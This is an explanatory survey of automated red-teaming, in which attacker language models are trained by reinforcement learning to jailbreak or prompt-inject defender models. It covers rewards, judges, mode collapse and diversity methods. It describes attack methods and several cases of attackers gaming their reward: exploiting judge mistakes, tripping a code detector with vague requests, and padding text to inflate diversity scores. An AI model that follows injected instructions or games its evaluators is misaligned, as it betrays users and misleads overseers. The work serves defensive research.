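# Attack environments and training dynamics in automated red-teaming of language models

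## How one language model is trained to attack another

Red-teaming means attacking one's own system to find its faults before an outsider does. Automated red-teaming uses one language model to find inputs that make another language model fail. A language model is a program that generates text one small piece (a token) at a time. Companies that build chatbots and software agents on such models train them to refuse some requests and to take instructions only from certain people. People still do much of the red-teaming by hand, but collecting attacks this way is slow and expensive, and a fixed list of attacks stops being useful once developers have trained their models against it. A model that writes attacks can produce thousands for each new version of a system and adapt them to that system's weaknesses.

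One language model, the attacker, writes attacks against another, the defender. A judge decides whether an attack succeeded. The judge may be a simple program, a classifier or a third language model.

### The training loop

Training starts from a goal, a short description of something the defender should not do. The attacker reads the goal and writes an attack, the defender replies, and the judge decides from the reply whether the attack reached the goal. The verdict is converted into a number called the reward. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the attacker's parameters so that attacks like the rewarded ones become more likely, and the process repeats with other goals. The attacker learns only from the reward and is never shown a correct answer.

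Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) describe a recent version of the loop, built at NVIDIA, in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*. They took the attacker's goals from garak, an open-source tool for finding vulnerabilities in language models. A large model turned each goal into specific examples, ways of disguising the request, and a rubric for judging replies. The attacker, a much smaller model, used these materials to write attacks, and a judge model applied the rubric to the defender's replies. The reward had three levels: low for output from which no attack could be extracted, slightly higher for a well-formed attack that failed, and high for a success. The trained attacker also beat its untrained version on goals absent from its training. Garak's own detectors determined success on those goals, so the gain cannot have come only from learning to satisfy the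 judge model.

The loop goes back to DeepMind's *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), in which Perez, Huang and colleagues attacked a chatbot built on Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, and used Gopher as the attacker too. The attacker had to write questions that would draw offensive replies, and a smaller classifier judged the replies. At first they prompted the attacker without training it, and 3.7% of the half million questions it wrote drew offensive replies, more than 18,000 in all. Reinforcement learning raised the rate above 40%, but 78% of the questions in that run contained the word "invisible", because the attacker had settled on asking the chatbot what it would do if nobody could see it. A version with a stronger penalty for drifting from the original model wrote questions about as difficult and as varied as those of paid human adversaries. The chatbot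 is now several generations old and its failure rates are only of historical interest, but the narrowing to one type of question has recurred with much newer models.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

What counts as a failure depends on who is writing to the model and what that person may ask of it. In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to give help its rules forbid. Suppose a model that helps with homework may explain how to plan an essay but must not write one. A pupil who gets it to write the essay by putting the request inside a story has jailbroken it.

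A prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions that its developer or user did not authorise. It is direct when the person typing to the model supplies it. For example, a user might give a translation service a paragraph containing an order to write a limerick instead, and the service might return a limerick. An injection is indirect when it sits in third-party content, such as a web page or the result of a tool the model has called. One harmless goal in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) is to persuade the user to exercise daily. A user might ask for a summary of a web page in which someone has planted such an instruction, and receive a summary that includes advice to go for a run.

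A judge that classifies harmful content in general can score many jailbreaks, because the content is objectionable whoever asks for it. Other failures depend on the request. Advice to exercise, for example, is harmless and sometimes the right answer, and it is a failure only when the user asked for something else. Beutel and colleagues point out that no general grader can judge such cases, so each goal needs its own test of success.

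### What the attacker maximises

In symbols, the attacker's objective is to make the following quantity as large as possible:

J(A) = E[ R(g, y) ] − β · KL(A ‖ A₀)

A is the attacker in training, and A₀ is a frozen reference model, usually a copy of the attacker from before training. The goal is g, the attack that A writes for it is x, and the defender's reply to x is y. R(g, y) is the reward, in the simplest case 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and E denotes the average over goals, attacks and replies. KL(A ‖ A₀), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the attacker's output probabilities have moved from those of the reference. It is the average, over attacks written by A, of the logarithm of the ratio of A's probability for the attack to A₀'s, and it is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. The number β sets the weight of this penalty. Perez and colleagues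 included such a penalty to keep the attacker from collapsing onto a single high-reward text.

Some arithmetic gives a feel for how weak the restraint can be. Suppose that A₀ would write a certain attack once in a million tries and that this attack always succeeds. An attacker that writes nothing else has a divergence of log(1,000,000), about 13.8. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, set β to 0.005. At that weight the penalty is 0.07, against a reward of 1. If a thousand such attacks existed, all equally rare and equally successful, spreading evenly over them would lower the penalty only to 0.035, so the attacker has almost nothing to gain from variety. At a β of 0.1 the single attack would cost 1.38, more than a success is worth, and the attacker would do better to stay near A₀ and mostly fail. (Tava's training algorithm rescales the rewards, so the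 figures are only indicative for those runs.)

### A worked case of GRPO

Many recent attackers learn through group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training models on mathematics problems. An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network to estimate the expected reward, which helps the algorithm distinguish a good output from an easy prompt. GRPO replaces that network's estimate with the average reward of a group of outputs that the model writes for the same prompt. An output's advantage is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. The update raises the probability of every token in an output with a positive advantage and lowers it when the advantage is negative. Clipping limits the incentive to move any token's probability far in one batch, and GRPO adds the KL penalty directly to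 the training loss.

Tava's experiment used groups of 16 attacks on one goal. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and two attacks in a group succeed, the mean reward is 2/16, or 0.125, and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), about 0.331. Each success then has an advantage of (1 − 0.125)/0.331, about +2.65, and each failure has an advantage of (0 − 0.125)/0.331, about −0.38. The update therefore pushes the model towards each successful attack more strongly than it pushes it away from each failed one.

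If all 16 attacks fail or all 16 succeed, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The attacker then learns nothing from that goal, even if some of the failed attacks came close. This is common early in training. In Tava's runs, only 39% of groups provided a learning signal at the start, compared with 89% by the end.

Dividing by the standard deviation is contested. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the division gives larger advantages to groups with little variation. Leaving it out, as one proposal does, reduces the weight of problems on which the model nearly always fails but occasionally succeeds. In the worked case, the advantages would shrink to +0.875 and −0.125, while a group with eight successes would have ±0.5. If total advantage is the sum of the absolute values, the group with two successes has about two thirds of the evenly split group's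 total with the division, and 44% without it. This reduction is a drawback for red-teaming, because the defender is nearly sound on goals where attacks rarely succeed, and developers learn most from new attacks on those goals.

The calculation does not depend on whether the two successful attacks resemble each other. If both used the same framing, both are reinforced, so the next group contains more attacks with that framing, and they account for more of the successes. A framing that the attacker has not yet tried earns no reward. This can lead to mode collapse, in which a trained attacker's output narrows to a few kinds of attack. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) examines when in training mode collapse begins and reports that updates to the defender delay it.

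### Measuring success and variety

Attack success rate (ASR) can mean the share of single attempts that succeed, or the share of goals on which at least one of a stated number of attempts succeeds. Tava reports ASR@1, which counts the first attack on each goal, and ASR@8, which counts a goal as reached if any of eight attacks works. These figures can differ widely. If an attacker succeeds on one attempt in eight, ASR@8 is 66% (1 − 0.875⁸) when the chance is the same for every goal and the attempts are independent, but 12.5% when one goal in eight is always reached and the others never are. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without its number of attempts, and a real adversary can usually try more than once.

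An attacker's success rate also depends on the defender. Transfer is success against defenders that the attacker did not train against. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker against OpenAI's GPT-4.1, then tested it on three smaller models from other developers. In conversations of up to five turns, it achieved between 82% and 93% of its goals, close to its rate of about 90% against GPT-4.1. Transfer at that level suggests that the models share weaknesses. It lets a developer practise attacks on a cheaper model than the one they want to test, and, as Perez and colleagues warned, it gives outsiders the same opportunity.

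The usual measure of diversity is the mean cosine distance between the attacks' embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate model assigns to a text, and texts with similar content get lists that point in similar directions. The cosine distance between two texts is one minus the cosine of the angle between their lists, so it is 0 when the lists point in the same direction and grows as the angle widens. For eight attacks on one goal, diversity is the average distance over the 28 possible pairs. Tava computes diversity within each goal so that differences in subject are not counted as differences in method. Padmakumar and colleagues instead report mean cosine similarity, where a low value means the attacks are varied.

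Embedding distance measures diversity only roughly. Beutel and colleagues found that an attacker could raise its diversity score simply by adding arbitrary text to its attacks, so they introduced a length penalty. Large differences are still informative. In their jailbreak experiment, with GPT-4 Turbo as the defender, an untrained attacker working from one example succeeded on 1% of attempts and had a diversity score of 0.24. An attacker trained with only a general harmfulness score and a length penalty succeeded on 96% of attempts, but its diversity score was 0.02.

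### Why a single trick leaves the defender weak

Developers usually want attacks in order to train the defender on them. The standard statement of that aim comes from image recognition, where Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

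In this formula, θ stands for the parameters of the model being defended, x for an input such as a photograph, and y for its correct label (no longer a defender's reply). E is the average over the data, δ is the adversary's change to the input, and S is the set of allowed changes. L is the loss, which is large when the model is wrong. The inner maximisation finds the most damaging allowed change, which is the attack. The outer minimisation adjusts θ so that even this change does little harm. For language models, S becomes the set of texts the attacker may send or plant, the judge's verdict replaces L, and a trained attacker replaces the inner maximisation. Training must also include harmless requests, since a defender could otherwise reduce its loss to zero by refusing everything.

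A low value of this objective guarantees that no attack in S succeeds, but only if the inner search has found the worst case. It guarantees nothing about attacks outside S. Mądry and colleagues had some evidence that their search had found the worst case, because the losses clustered tightly when they restarted it from 100,000 random points around an image. An attacker that keeps writing the same trick provides no comparable evidence.

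To illustrate the consequence with invented numbers, suppose four framings sometimes get the homework helper to write an essay, and its developer then trains it on attacks that use the story framing.

| Framing of the request | Success before training | Success after training |
|---|---|---|
| A story in which a character writes the essay | 90% | 5% |
| A language that the helper handles poorly | 60% | 60% |
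| A claim to be a teacher | 50% | 50% |
| Many small requests that add up to an essay | 40% | 40% |

An attacker that used all four framings equally would succeed 60% of the time. One that always tells the story succeeds 90% of the time, so a reward for success alone favours the story. After the developer trains the helper on those attacks, the same attacker succeeds 5% of the time, and the helper looks almost safe. But a pupil who tries each framing once still gets the essay with probability 1 − (0.95 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6), or 89%. That probability was 99% before the training, so the actual exposure has fallen by only 10 points, while the measured success rate has fallen by 85.

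The example is too pessimistic in assuming that training against one framing gives no protection against others. Some protection does seem to carry over, though unevenly. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a defender alongside an attacker whose output had narrowed. The defender's failure rate fell from 18.8% to 4.7% on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, but only from 39.3% to 24.0% on the "Do Anything Now" jailbreaks, which were unlike the attacks in training. The researchers suggest that the narrow attacks may explain the smaller improvement, but they did not test this by training against a more varied attacker.

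### What a designer can change

Experiments since 2022 have varied four parts of this arrangement. One is the attack environment, which consists of the defender's task, where the attacker can write, the attacker's goal, what it can see of the result, and the test of success. An attacker that controls one line of a web page has to learn different skills than one that holds a whole conversation. GPT-Red, an attacker from 2026, trained in environments made from ordinary tasks.

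The success criterion matters because the attacker optimises for whatever the judge rewards, including the judge's mistakes. Perez and colleagues worried about classifiers that miss whole classes of harm. Beutel and colleagues add that an attacker may score well by exploiting weaknesses in the judge even when the defender has done nothing wrong. A judge may be harder to fool if it answers a narrow question about a specific goal instead of scoring general harmfulness, but somebody has to write a question for every goal.

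Designers can also try to increase the diversity of attacks directly by rewarding the attacker for novelty, giving it more varied goals, or training it to sample many good attacks instead of maximizing reward. Each method needs a definition of what makes two attacks different, and embedding distance is a questionable one.

The attacker's training also depends on whether the defender is updated. Against a fixed defender, a single trick keeps working throughout training. If the defender learns too, the trick stops working, but by then an attacker that has collapsed onto it may have few alternatives to build on. In 2022, Perez and colleagues proposed training the two models jointly, by analogy with image generators that learn by competing against a detector of fakes. But Bullwinkel and colleagues found that when attacker and defender both start untrained, the defender comes to dominate, because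 deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing new ones. Once nearly every attack fails, most GRPO groups contain no successes, and the attacker has almost nothing to learn from.

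## Writing the goals and grading rules automatically (Beutel and colleagues, 2024)

The attackers that Perez and colleagues used in 2022 tended to be either varied or effective, and OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) described the same trade-off. The work it announced, by Beutel and colleagues, splits the job into two parts. A language model writes many goals, which need only be varied, and reinforcement learning then trains an attacker to reach them. Much of the variety therefore comes from the goals, and the effectiveness comes from the training.

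### A rule for every goal

Each goal has an instruction, which tells the attacker what to make the defender do, and a criterion, which tells the judge what to look for in the reply. For prompt injections, the researchers gave a model two examples and asked for 200 more. One example paired the instruction "say you have won a car" with the criterion "mentions winning a car". For jailbreaks, they took a public collection of requests that human red-teamers had written for Anthropic and had a model rewrite each one as an instruction and a criterion. The criteria had to be specific. A request about embezzlement needed a criterion about embezzlement, because replies about other crimes would also meet a criterion about crime in general.

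The criterion becomes a yes/no question about the defender's reply. A judge model reads the question and the reply, and the reward is the probability it assigns to "yes", so a borderline reply can get a reward between 0 and 1. This is a rule-based reward. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, had already used such probabilities to train models in when and how to refuse, with a set of propositions such as whether a reply contains judgmental language. Beutel and colleagues had a model write a separate rule for each goal.

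An invented example shows why this matters. A library's chatbot must not give away the endings of mystery novels, and a general classifier flags any reply that does. One of the attacker's goals is to find out who committed the murder in a novel set in an orchard. The rule for that goal asks, "Does this text name the murderer in the orchard novel?" Two attacks draw these replies:

- "In the orchard novel, the beekeeper is the murderer."
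- "In the lighthouse novel, the keeper faked his own death."

The general classifier flags both replies, but only the one about the beekeeper satisfies the rule. Suppose there are 500 goals, one for each novel, and the chatbot guards every ending except the lighthouse novel's. If the general classifier judges the replies, an attacker that always asks about the lighthouse novel succeeds on all 500 goals. With a separate rule for each goal, it succeeds on one, or 0.2%, and can improve only by learning how to get the other endings.

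The rule closes the loophole only if the judge applies it correctly. In *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker against a financial-services system, using a goal generator that also writes success criteria. Their judge was Claude Opus 4.8. They picked out 274 replies that the judge had counted as successes even though its own explanations suggested some other fault. One researcher checked each reply against its goal and found that the attack had missed the goal in all 274. The researchers chose these cases because they looked suspect, so the count does not show how often the judge is wrong. In their example of the error, the goal is to obtain a cake recipe, and the judge marks a reply as a success when it contains somebody's contact details but no recipe. A specialised scoring model rejected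 223 of the 274 false successes. But on a broader set of replies, it also rejected about a third of those that Opus had counted as successes, so it may be rejecting some real successes too.

Another option is to replace the judge model with code. In *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI project that included two of the 2024 researchers, a language model wrote each task and a Python program to grade it. The model also wrote sample replies that should pass or fail. The team discarded tasks whose programs misjudged these samples, then reviewed the rest by hand. Code can check whether a reply reveals a PIN, but the team left out jailbreaks because it had no objective way to grade them. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI still uses a judge model for those, with a rubric for the particular violation.

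A program can also test for the wrong thing. In early trials, Padmakumar and colleagues used garak's malware detector to reward an attacker, but the detector checks only whether a reply contains code. The attacker learned to ask vaguely for a script for security purposes, and the replies usually contained enough code to trigger the detector.

### Rewarding attempts that differ from earlier ones

Varied goals do not guarantee varied methods. Beutel and colleagues found that an attacker might ask for one satirical article after another and change only the subject. They therefore trained it on sequences of five attempts at the same goal. After each attempt, a message tells the attacker whether it succeeded and whether it was too similar to earlier attempts, then asks for a different attack. From the second attempt on, the reward includes a measure of difference:

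D = 1 − max over earlier attempts of sim(new attempt, earlier attempt)

Here sim is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings. Because D depends on the most similar earlier attempt, the attacker cannot do well by alternating between two attacks. If it writes A, then B, then A again, the third attempt has a similarity of 1 to the first, and D is zero. An average over earlier attempts would have given the third attempt partial credit. The researchers rescale D within each batch because a longer history tends to contain a closer match. Each attempt earns only its own reward, so the attacker gains nothing from a weak attack that leads to a better one.

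The full reward is a product:

R = success × closeness × D × brevity

The closeness term applies only to the first attempt. The attacker's prompt includes a plain example of an attack on the goal, usually an ineffective one, and the term rewards attacks that stay close to it. Since each goal has its own example, this keeps attacks on different goals distinct. The brevity term is the length penalty, which can at most halve the reward. The researchers multiplied the terms so that high scores on some could not make up for a low score on another.

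Ordinary cosine similarity mixes subject and style. All attempts at one goal share a subject, which makes them look alike however the attacker phrases them. An attacker could therefore raise D by changing the subject, and so abandoning the goal. To separate the two, the researchers take the embeddings of the example attacks for all goals in the batch and use a standard procedure, QR decomposition, to find a set of perpendicular directions that span them. They call the space these directions span the goal subspace. If Q is the matrix whose columns are those directions, each of length 1, and φ(x) is the embedding of attack x as a row of numbers, then

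φ_style(x) = φ(x) − φ(x)QQᵀ

The subtraction removes the part of the embedding that lies in the goal subspace, and D then compares what remains. A toy version with four coordinates shows the effect. Suppose the goals span the first two coordinates, and three attacks on the library's chatbot have these embeddings:

| Attack | Embedding | Embedding without the goal subspace |
|---|---|---|
| A: the orchard novel, asked as a riddle | (0.8, 0, 0.6, 0) | (0, 0, 0.6, 0) |
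| B: the lighthouse novel, asked as a riddle | (0, 0.8, 0.6, 0) | (0, 0, 0.6, 0) |
| C: the orchard novel, asked as a quiz | (0.8, 0, 0, 0.6) | (0, 0, 0, 0.6) |

By ordinary cosine distance, A is further from B (0.64) than from C (0.36), although A and B use the same trick. After the subtraction, the distance from A to B is 0 and the distance from A to C is 1.

Style and subject separate less cleanly in real text. The example attacks have a style as well as a subject, so the subtraction also removes any stylistic features along the same directions. Some later attackers learned to satisfy diversity measures without changing their methods much.

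### Results on prompt injection

The defender in both of OpenAI's experiments was GPT-4 Turbo, now long superseded, and the attackers were models without safety training, about the size of GPT-3.5. For indirect prompt injection, the goals were mostly nuisances, such as making the defender include a certain link or answer in a certain style. The attackers trained on 4,664 examples in which their text appeared in web pages. The test used 1,102 examples with new goals and placed the text in function call results instead. The researchers trained each method three times and gave each attacker ten attempts per goal.

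An untrained attacker given one example succeeded on 2% of attempts. Training on single attempts, with the rules and the closeness term, raised the success rate to 32%, and training on sequences raised it to 42%. When D measured only style, the rate was 35%.

Overall diversity stayed between 0.20 and 0.23. The researchers compared attacks made at the same step on different goals, and those differ in subject whatever the attacker does. Style diversity varied more. It was 0.78 for the untrained attacker, 0.56 after training on single attempts, 0.50 after training on sequences, and 0.62 when D measured only style. Compared with ordinary sequence training, measuring only style raised style diversity by 0.12 and lowered success by 7 points. The size of this tradeoff is uncertain because each method had only three runs and one of the style scores had a spread of 0.14.

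In sample attacks, the attacker trained on single attempts repeated itself almost word for word across ten tries, while the one trained for style changed its phrasing. But at the same step, the style-trained attacker tended to open its attacks on different goals in much the same way. D compares attempts only within one sequence, so an attacker can learn a single routine of varied attacks and repeat it for every goal.

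Beutel and colleagues used the rules to judge replies in the test as well as in training, so some of the measured success may come from replies that satisfied the rules without obeying the injection. They report only anecdotal evidence that narrow rules reduce this risk.

### Results on jailbreaks

The researchers could compare their method with older ones on jailbreaks, because a general harm classifier, OpenAI's Moderation API, could score the replies. They used 5,000 requests for training and 654 for testing. They counted an attack as successful if the classifier scored the reply above 0.5 in any category of harm, and separately measured how often the reply satisfied the goal's own rule. One baseline was a curiosity method, which adds a reward for attacks unlike those in earlier batches.

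| Attacker | Success by the harm classifier | Success by the goal's rule | Diversity | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, one example | 1% | not reported | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Trained on the harm classifier alone | 96% | 0% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Curiosity method | 69% | 1% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Rules and closeness, single attempts | 89% | 15% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Sequences of attempts | 86% | 3% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
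| Sequences, with D measuring only style | 79% | 3% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The new methods lost between 7 and 17 points of success, as measured by the harm classifier, but produced several times the diversity. They also had higher success and diversity than the curiosity method, although that method's success rate varied so much between runs (by 42 points) that its average is not very informative.

The results in the column for the goals' own rules are much worse. An attacker with an 86% success rate as measured by the classifier reached its assigned goal only 3% of the time. Its other successes were harmful replies to some other request, like the spoiler about the lighthouse. Training on sequences produced more varied attacks than training on single attempts but reached fewer of the stated goals, so part of the added variety may be drift away from the subject. In the published samples, some late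 attempts have nothing to do with their goals.

The likely cause is how the researchers combined the two judges. For jailbreaks, the success term was the average of the classifier's score and the rule's score. In the library example, an attacker that always asks about the lighthouse would score 1 from the classifier and almost always 0 from the rule, so its average would be 0.5 on almost every goal. Pursuing the stated goal could double that, but only if the attacker found a way to get each ending, and it would risk losing the 0.5 while it searched. If the researchers had multiplied the two scores, the lighthouse attack would have scored 0 on 499 of the 500 goals. They mention multiplication as an alternative and note that it would change the learning. Bullwinkel and colleagues later did multiply, so in their reward a reply unrelated to the goal scores 0 however harmful it is. Multiplication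 has its own drawback early in training, since an attacker that rarely satisfies both judges gets little signal.

In further runs of this experiment, one for each variant, the rules alone did little to increase diversity. Most of the gain came from the closeness term. The injection experiment is therefore better evidence for generated rules, because the rule was the only measure of success and the attacker had no easier judge to satisfy.

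### Training for goals of an unfamiliar kind

OpenAI's test goals were new but of the same kinds as the training goals. In April 2026, Padmakumar and colleagues tested whether an attacker could handle kinds of goal it had not been trained on. They trained it on goals such as eliciting insults, threats or software licence keys, and tested it on others such as eliciting code that imports nonexistent packages. Each goal came with 100 generated examples, 20 disguises and a rubric of five yes/no questions. Every training prompt gave the attacker one example and one disguise, so the prompts already supplied much of the variety. The attacker was Qwen3-8B, an open model with ordinary safety training.

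The three reward levels in their diversity experiments were −0.2 for malformed output, 0 for a failed attack and +0.2 for a success. Because the two kinds of failure are scored differently, the attacker can learn the format from a group of outputs before any attack has worked. The paper gives the top level as 1.0 in the main text but 0.2 in the appendix on diversity, even for what seems to be the same run. Under GRPO this difference has no effect when every output in a group is well formed, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the scale, but it matters when some are malformed. For example, in a group with one malformed output, three failures and one success, the advantages are about −1.58, 0 and +1.58 if success earns 0.2, so the update does not discourage the failed attacks. If success earns 1.0, the advantages are about −0.84, −0.37 and +1.97.

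On familiar kinds of goal, the attacker that did best in validation succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 34% for the untrained model. On unfamiliar kinds, it succeeded 29% of the time, compared with 21%. Another trained attacker reached 38% on the unfamiliar goals, but it had not done best in validation, so 29% is a fairer estimate of what a developer would get. Each figure comes from a single run.

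The much smaller gain on unfamiliar goals has more than one possible explanation. For some of those goals, success peaked after one pass through the training data and then fell, which suggests overfitting to the training goals. The scoring also differed, with a model applying the rubrics to familiar goals and garak's detectors scoring the unfamiliar ones. On some unfamiliar goals, every attacker scored zero because the generated prompts had drifted from what the detector was built to detect. For example, one detector required an image link in a particular format, but the prompts did not make clear that the reply had to contain an image. A model that writes goals automatically can therefore give the attacker a slightly different task from the one the developer wants to test.

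Training made successful attacks slightly less varied than those of the untrained model. To counter this, Padmakumar and colleagues collected attacks that the untrained model had written for the training prompts and added a reward for low average similarity to this fixed reference set. OpenAI's closeness term, by contrast, rewarded similarity to an example. The new reward does not compare the attacker's new attacks with one another, so an attacker could in principle earn the full reward by repeating a single attack that is unlike all the references.

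The term helped when Qwen3-8B was the attacker, defender and judge, and training lasted one pass through the data. Success on familiar goals fell a little, success on unfamiliar goals rose, and the successful attacks became more varied than the untrained model's. The researchers then added the term to their best configuration, which used Google's Gemma-3-12b-it as both defender and judge and trained for three passes. Training collapsed, and the attacker rarely succeeded even on familiar goals.

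They could not explain the collapse and lacked the computing power to investigate it. The two configurations differ in defender, judge and length of training, so comparing them does not isolate a cause. The weighting may have contributed, because the dissimilarity term counted as much as the success reward. If a success added only 0.2 to the reward, lowering the average similarity by 0.2 added just as much. But the configuration that worked used the same weights and reward levels, so they cannot be the whole explanation.

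## Sampling many kinds of attack instead of maximising one (curiosity rewards and GFlowNets)

An attacker may need a reward for variety to succeed at all. In *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2-large to write prompts that made the larger GPT-2-xl continue with toxic text. The reward combined a classifier's confidence that the continuation was toxic with the cosine distances between prompts in the same batch. Attackers trained this way drew toxic text 31% of the time, compared with less than 1% when GPT-2-xl wrote unprompted. Without the distance term, the attacker wrote prompts made almost entirely of the words "would" and "you", and none of them drew toxic text. In a second experiment, which aimed to make a version of GPT-3 state falsehoods, an attacker trained without the term wrote the same prompt in 61 of 100 samples.

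The "would" and "you" attacker collapsed onto prompts that did not work, although an attacker that only maximises reward might be expected to settle on ones that do. The distance term may therefore have helped the runs that used it to find successful prompts as well as vary them. But it did not produce much variety. The five prompts printed from one of the GPT-3 runs all begin with Republicans accusing somebody of something, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some mode collapse remained.

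### Rewarding novelty

A distance measured within one batch does not stop an attacker from writing the same batch again. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, therefore compared each attack with everything the attacker had written earlier in training. Their attacker maximises

E[ R(y) − λ_E log A(x) + λ₁B₁(x) + λ₂B₂(x) ] − β · KL(A ‖ A₀)

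The first and last terms are the usual reward and KL penalty. The term −log A(x) is large when the attacker was unlikely to write x, and its average is the attacker's entropy, which measures how random its output is. B₁ and B₂ are the novelty rewards. B₁ falls as an attack shares more word sequences with earlier attacks, and B₂ falls as its embedding becomes more similar to theirs. The λs are fixed weights.

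An attacker that picks evenly among four memorised attacks keeps an entropy of log 4, about 1.39, however long training lasts, but its novelty reward falls as it repeats them. In Hong and colleagues' tests, the entropy bonus alone slightly increased variety of meaning but not variety of wording, while the novelty terms increased both. A larger β also increased variety but made the attacks less successful, and sampling at a higher temperature (which makes unlikely words more likely) did much worse than the full method.

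The attacker was a GPT-2 model with 137 million parameters. When the task was to extend film reviews so that another GPT-2 would continue them offensively, the curiosity reward made attacks more varied without making them less successful. Against two models trained to follow instructions, it made attacks both more varied and more successful. One of the methods used for comparison was meant to be Casper and colleagues' method, but Hong and colleagues describe it as rewarding varied replies from the defender, whereas the original rewarded varied prompts.

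Their result against Llama 2, a model with safety training, is less convincing. They report 196 prompts that drew toxic replies, but the four replies they print are odd rather than toxic. In one, Llama 2 says that college football is not a real activity. In another, it says that a child cannot do anything for a parent, which the classifier rated 85% likely to be toxic. Rewarding novelty pushes the attacker towards unfamiliar text, where a judge may also be less reliable.

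### Treating success as a constraint

*DiveR-CT* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) identified another weakness in the curiosity reward. Each new attack affects it less as the history grows. Suppose an attacker has written 10,000 attacks and finds one whose average similarity to them is 0.1. If it writes that attack another 1,000 times, the average rises only to 0.18, so the attack still looks novel. *DiveR-CT* instead compares each attack only with its 16 nearest neighbours in the history, so after 16 repetitions the average similarity is 1 and the attack no longer counts as novel.

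They also stopped maximising success. The attacker maximises novelty and entropy, with the usual KL penalty, on condition that the judge's average score for the defender's replies reaches a threshold c. In simplified form, training solves

max over A, min over λ ≥ 0, of N(A) + λ · ( E[p] − c )

where N(A) collects the novelty, entropy and KL terms and p is the probability the judge assigns to "unsafe". The weight λ rises while the average score is below c and falls when it is above, so once the attacker succeeds often enough, it gains little from succeeding more. A second constraint of the same kind keeps the attacks readable.

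To compare diversity fairly, the researchers tuned the curiosity method to reach similar success rates. The defender was a GPT-2 model trained to follow instructions, and each figure averages three runs. Both diversity measures cover only successful attacks.

| Method | Success per attempt | Diversity of meaning | Diversity of wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for success alone | 89% | 0.03 | 0.04 |
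| Curiosity, standard weight on success | 87% | 0.36 | 0.57 |
| DiveR-CT, threshold 0.9 | 87% | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| Curiosity, lower weight | 69% | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| DiveR-CT, threshold 0.7 | 69% | 0.39 | 0.83 |

Most of the improvement in diversity of meaning comes from having any novelty reward. DiveR-CT scores 0.02 or 0.03 higher than the curiosity method, which is close to the spread between runs, though it adds more to variety of wording at the higher success rate. Giving the curiosity method the nearest-neighbour reward raised its diversity of meaning from 0.36 to 0.39 at a success rate just under 50%, compared with 0.40 for DiveR-CT. The nearest-neighbour reward therefore seems to matter more than the constraint for diversity of meaning.

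The constraint also makes the success rate follow the threshold closely, whereas the curiosity method needs a new weight for each defender and succeeded much less often when the researchers switched to Llama 2 and Llama 3 models. The constrained attacks also held up better under a second classifier that wasn't used in training, which is consistent with the attacker having less reason to seek the first classifier's highest scores. But the constraint applies only to the average score, so an attacker can meet a threshold of 0.7 with seven attacks that score 1 and three that score 0. Some of the variety may therefore come from attacks that fail.

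### Two kinds of attack

The remaining alternative is to train the attacker to sample attacks in proportion to their reward. To see how this differs from maximising reward, suppose two kinds of attack have invented success rates of 30% and 20%, and the attacker starts by using each half the time. Each update multiplies each kind's share of the attacks by its success rate, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%.

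| Updates | Share of the 30% kind | Share of the 20% kind |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 2 | 69% | 31% |
| 5 | 88% | 12% |
| 10 | 98% | 2% |

An attacker that samples in proportion to reward settles on using the kind of attack that succeeds 30% of the time for 60% of its attempts, and the kind that succeeds 20% of the time for the other 40%. This sampler succeeds 26% of the time, compared with almost 30% for the reward-maximising attacker after ten updates, but it covers both kinds much more reliably. In ten attacks, it has a 99% chance of trying the 20% kind at least once, compared with 16% for the other attacker. If a developer then trains the defender to resist the 30% kind completely, the sampler still succeeds 8% of the time and the other attacker 0.3%.

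### How a GFlowNet learns to sample

A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, is a model trained to produce objects with probabilities proportional to a reward. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, applied the method to attacks. They give each possible attack x a weight

W(x) = exp( s(x)/β ) · A₀(x)^(1/γ)

Here s(x) is the logarithm of the probability that the judge assigns to "toxic", averaged over several of the defender's replies. The second factor favours text that is probable under the reference model A₀, since a simple filter could catch gibberish. The constants β and γ set how strongly each factor counts. The goal is to generate each attack x with probability W(x)/Z, where Z is the sum of the weights of all possible attacks.

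Nobody can compute that sum, so training treats Z as one more number to learn. For each attack in a batch, the loss is

L(x) = ( log Z + log A(x) − log W(x) )²

If the loss is zero for every attack, A(x) equals the target, W(x)/Z. The loss applies to any text, regardless of its source, so training draws each example with equal probability from either the current attacker (sometimes sampled at an altered temperature) or a store of earlier attacks.

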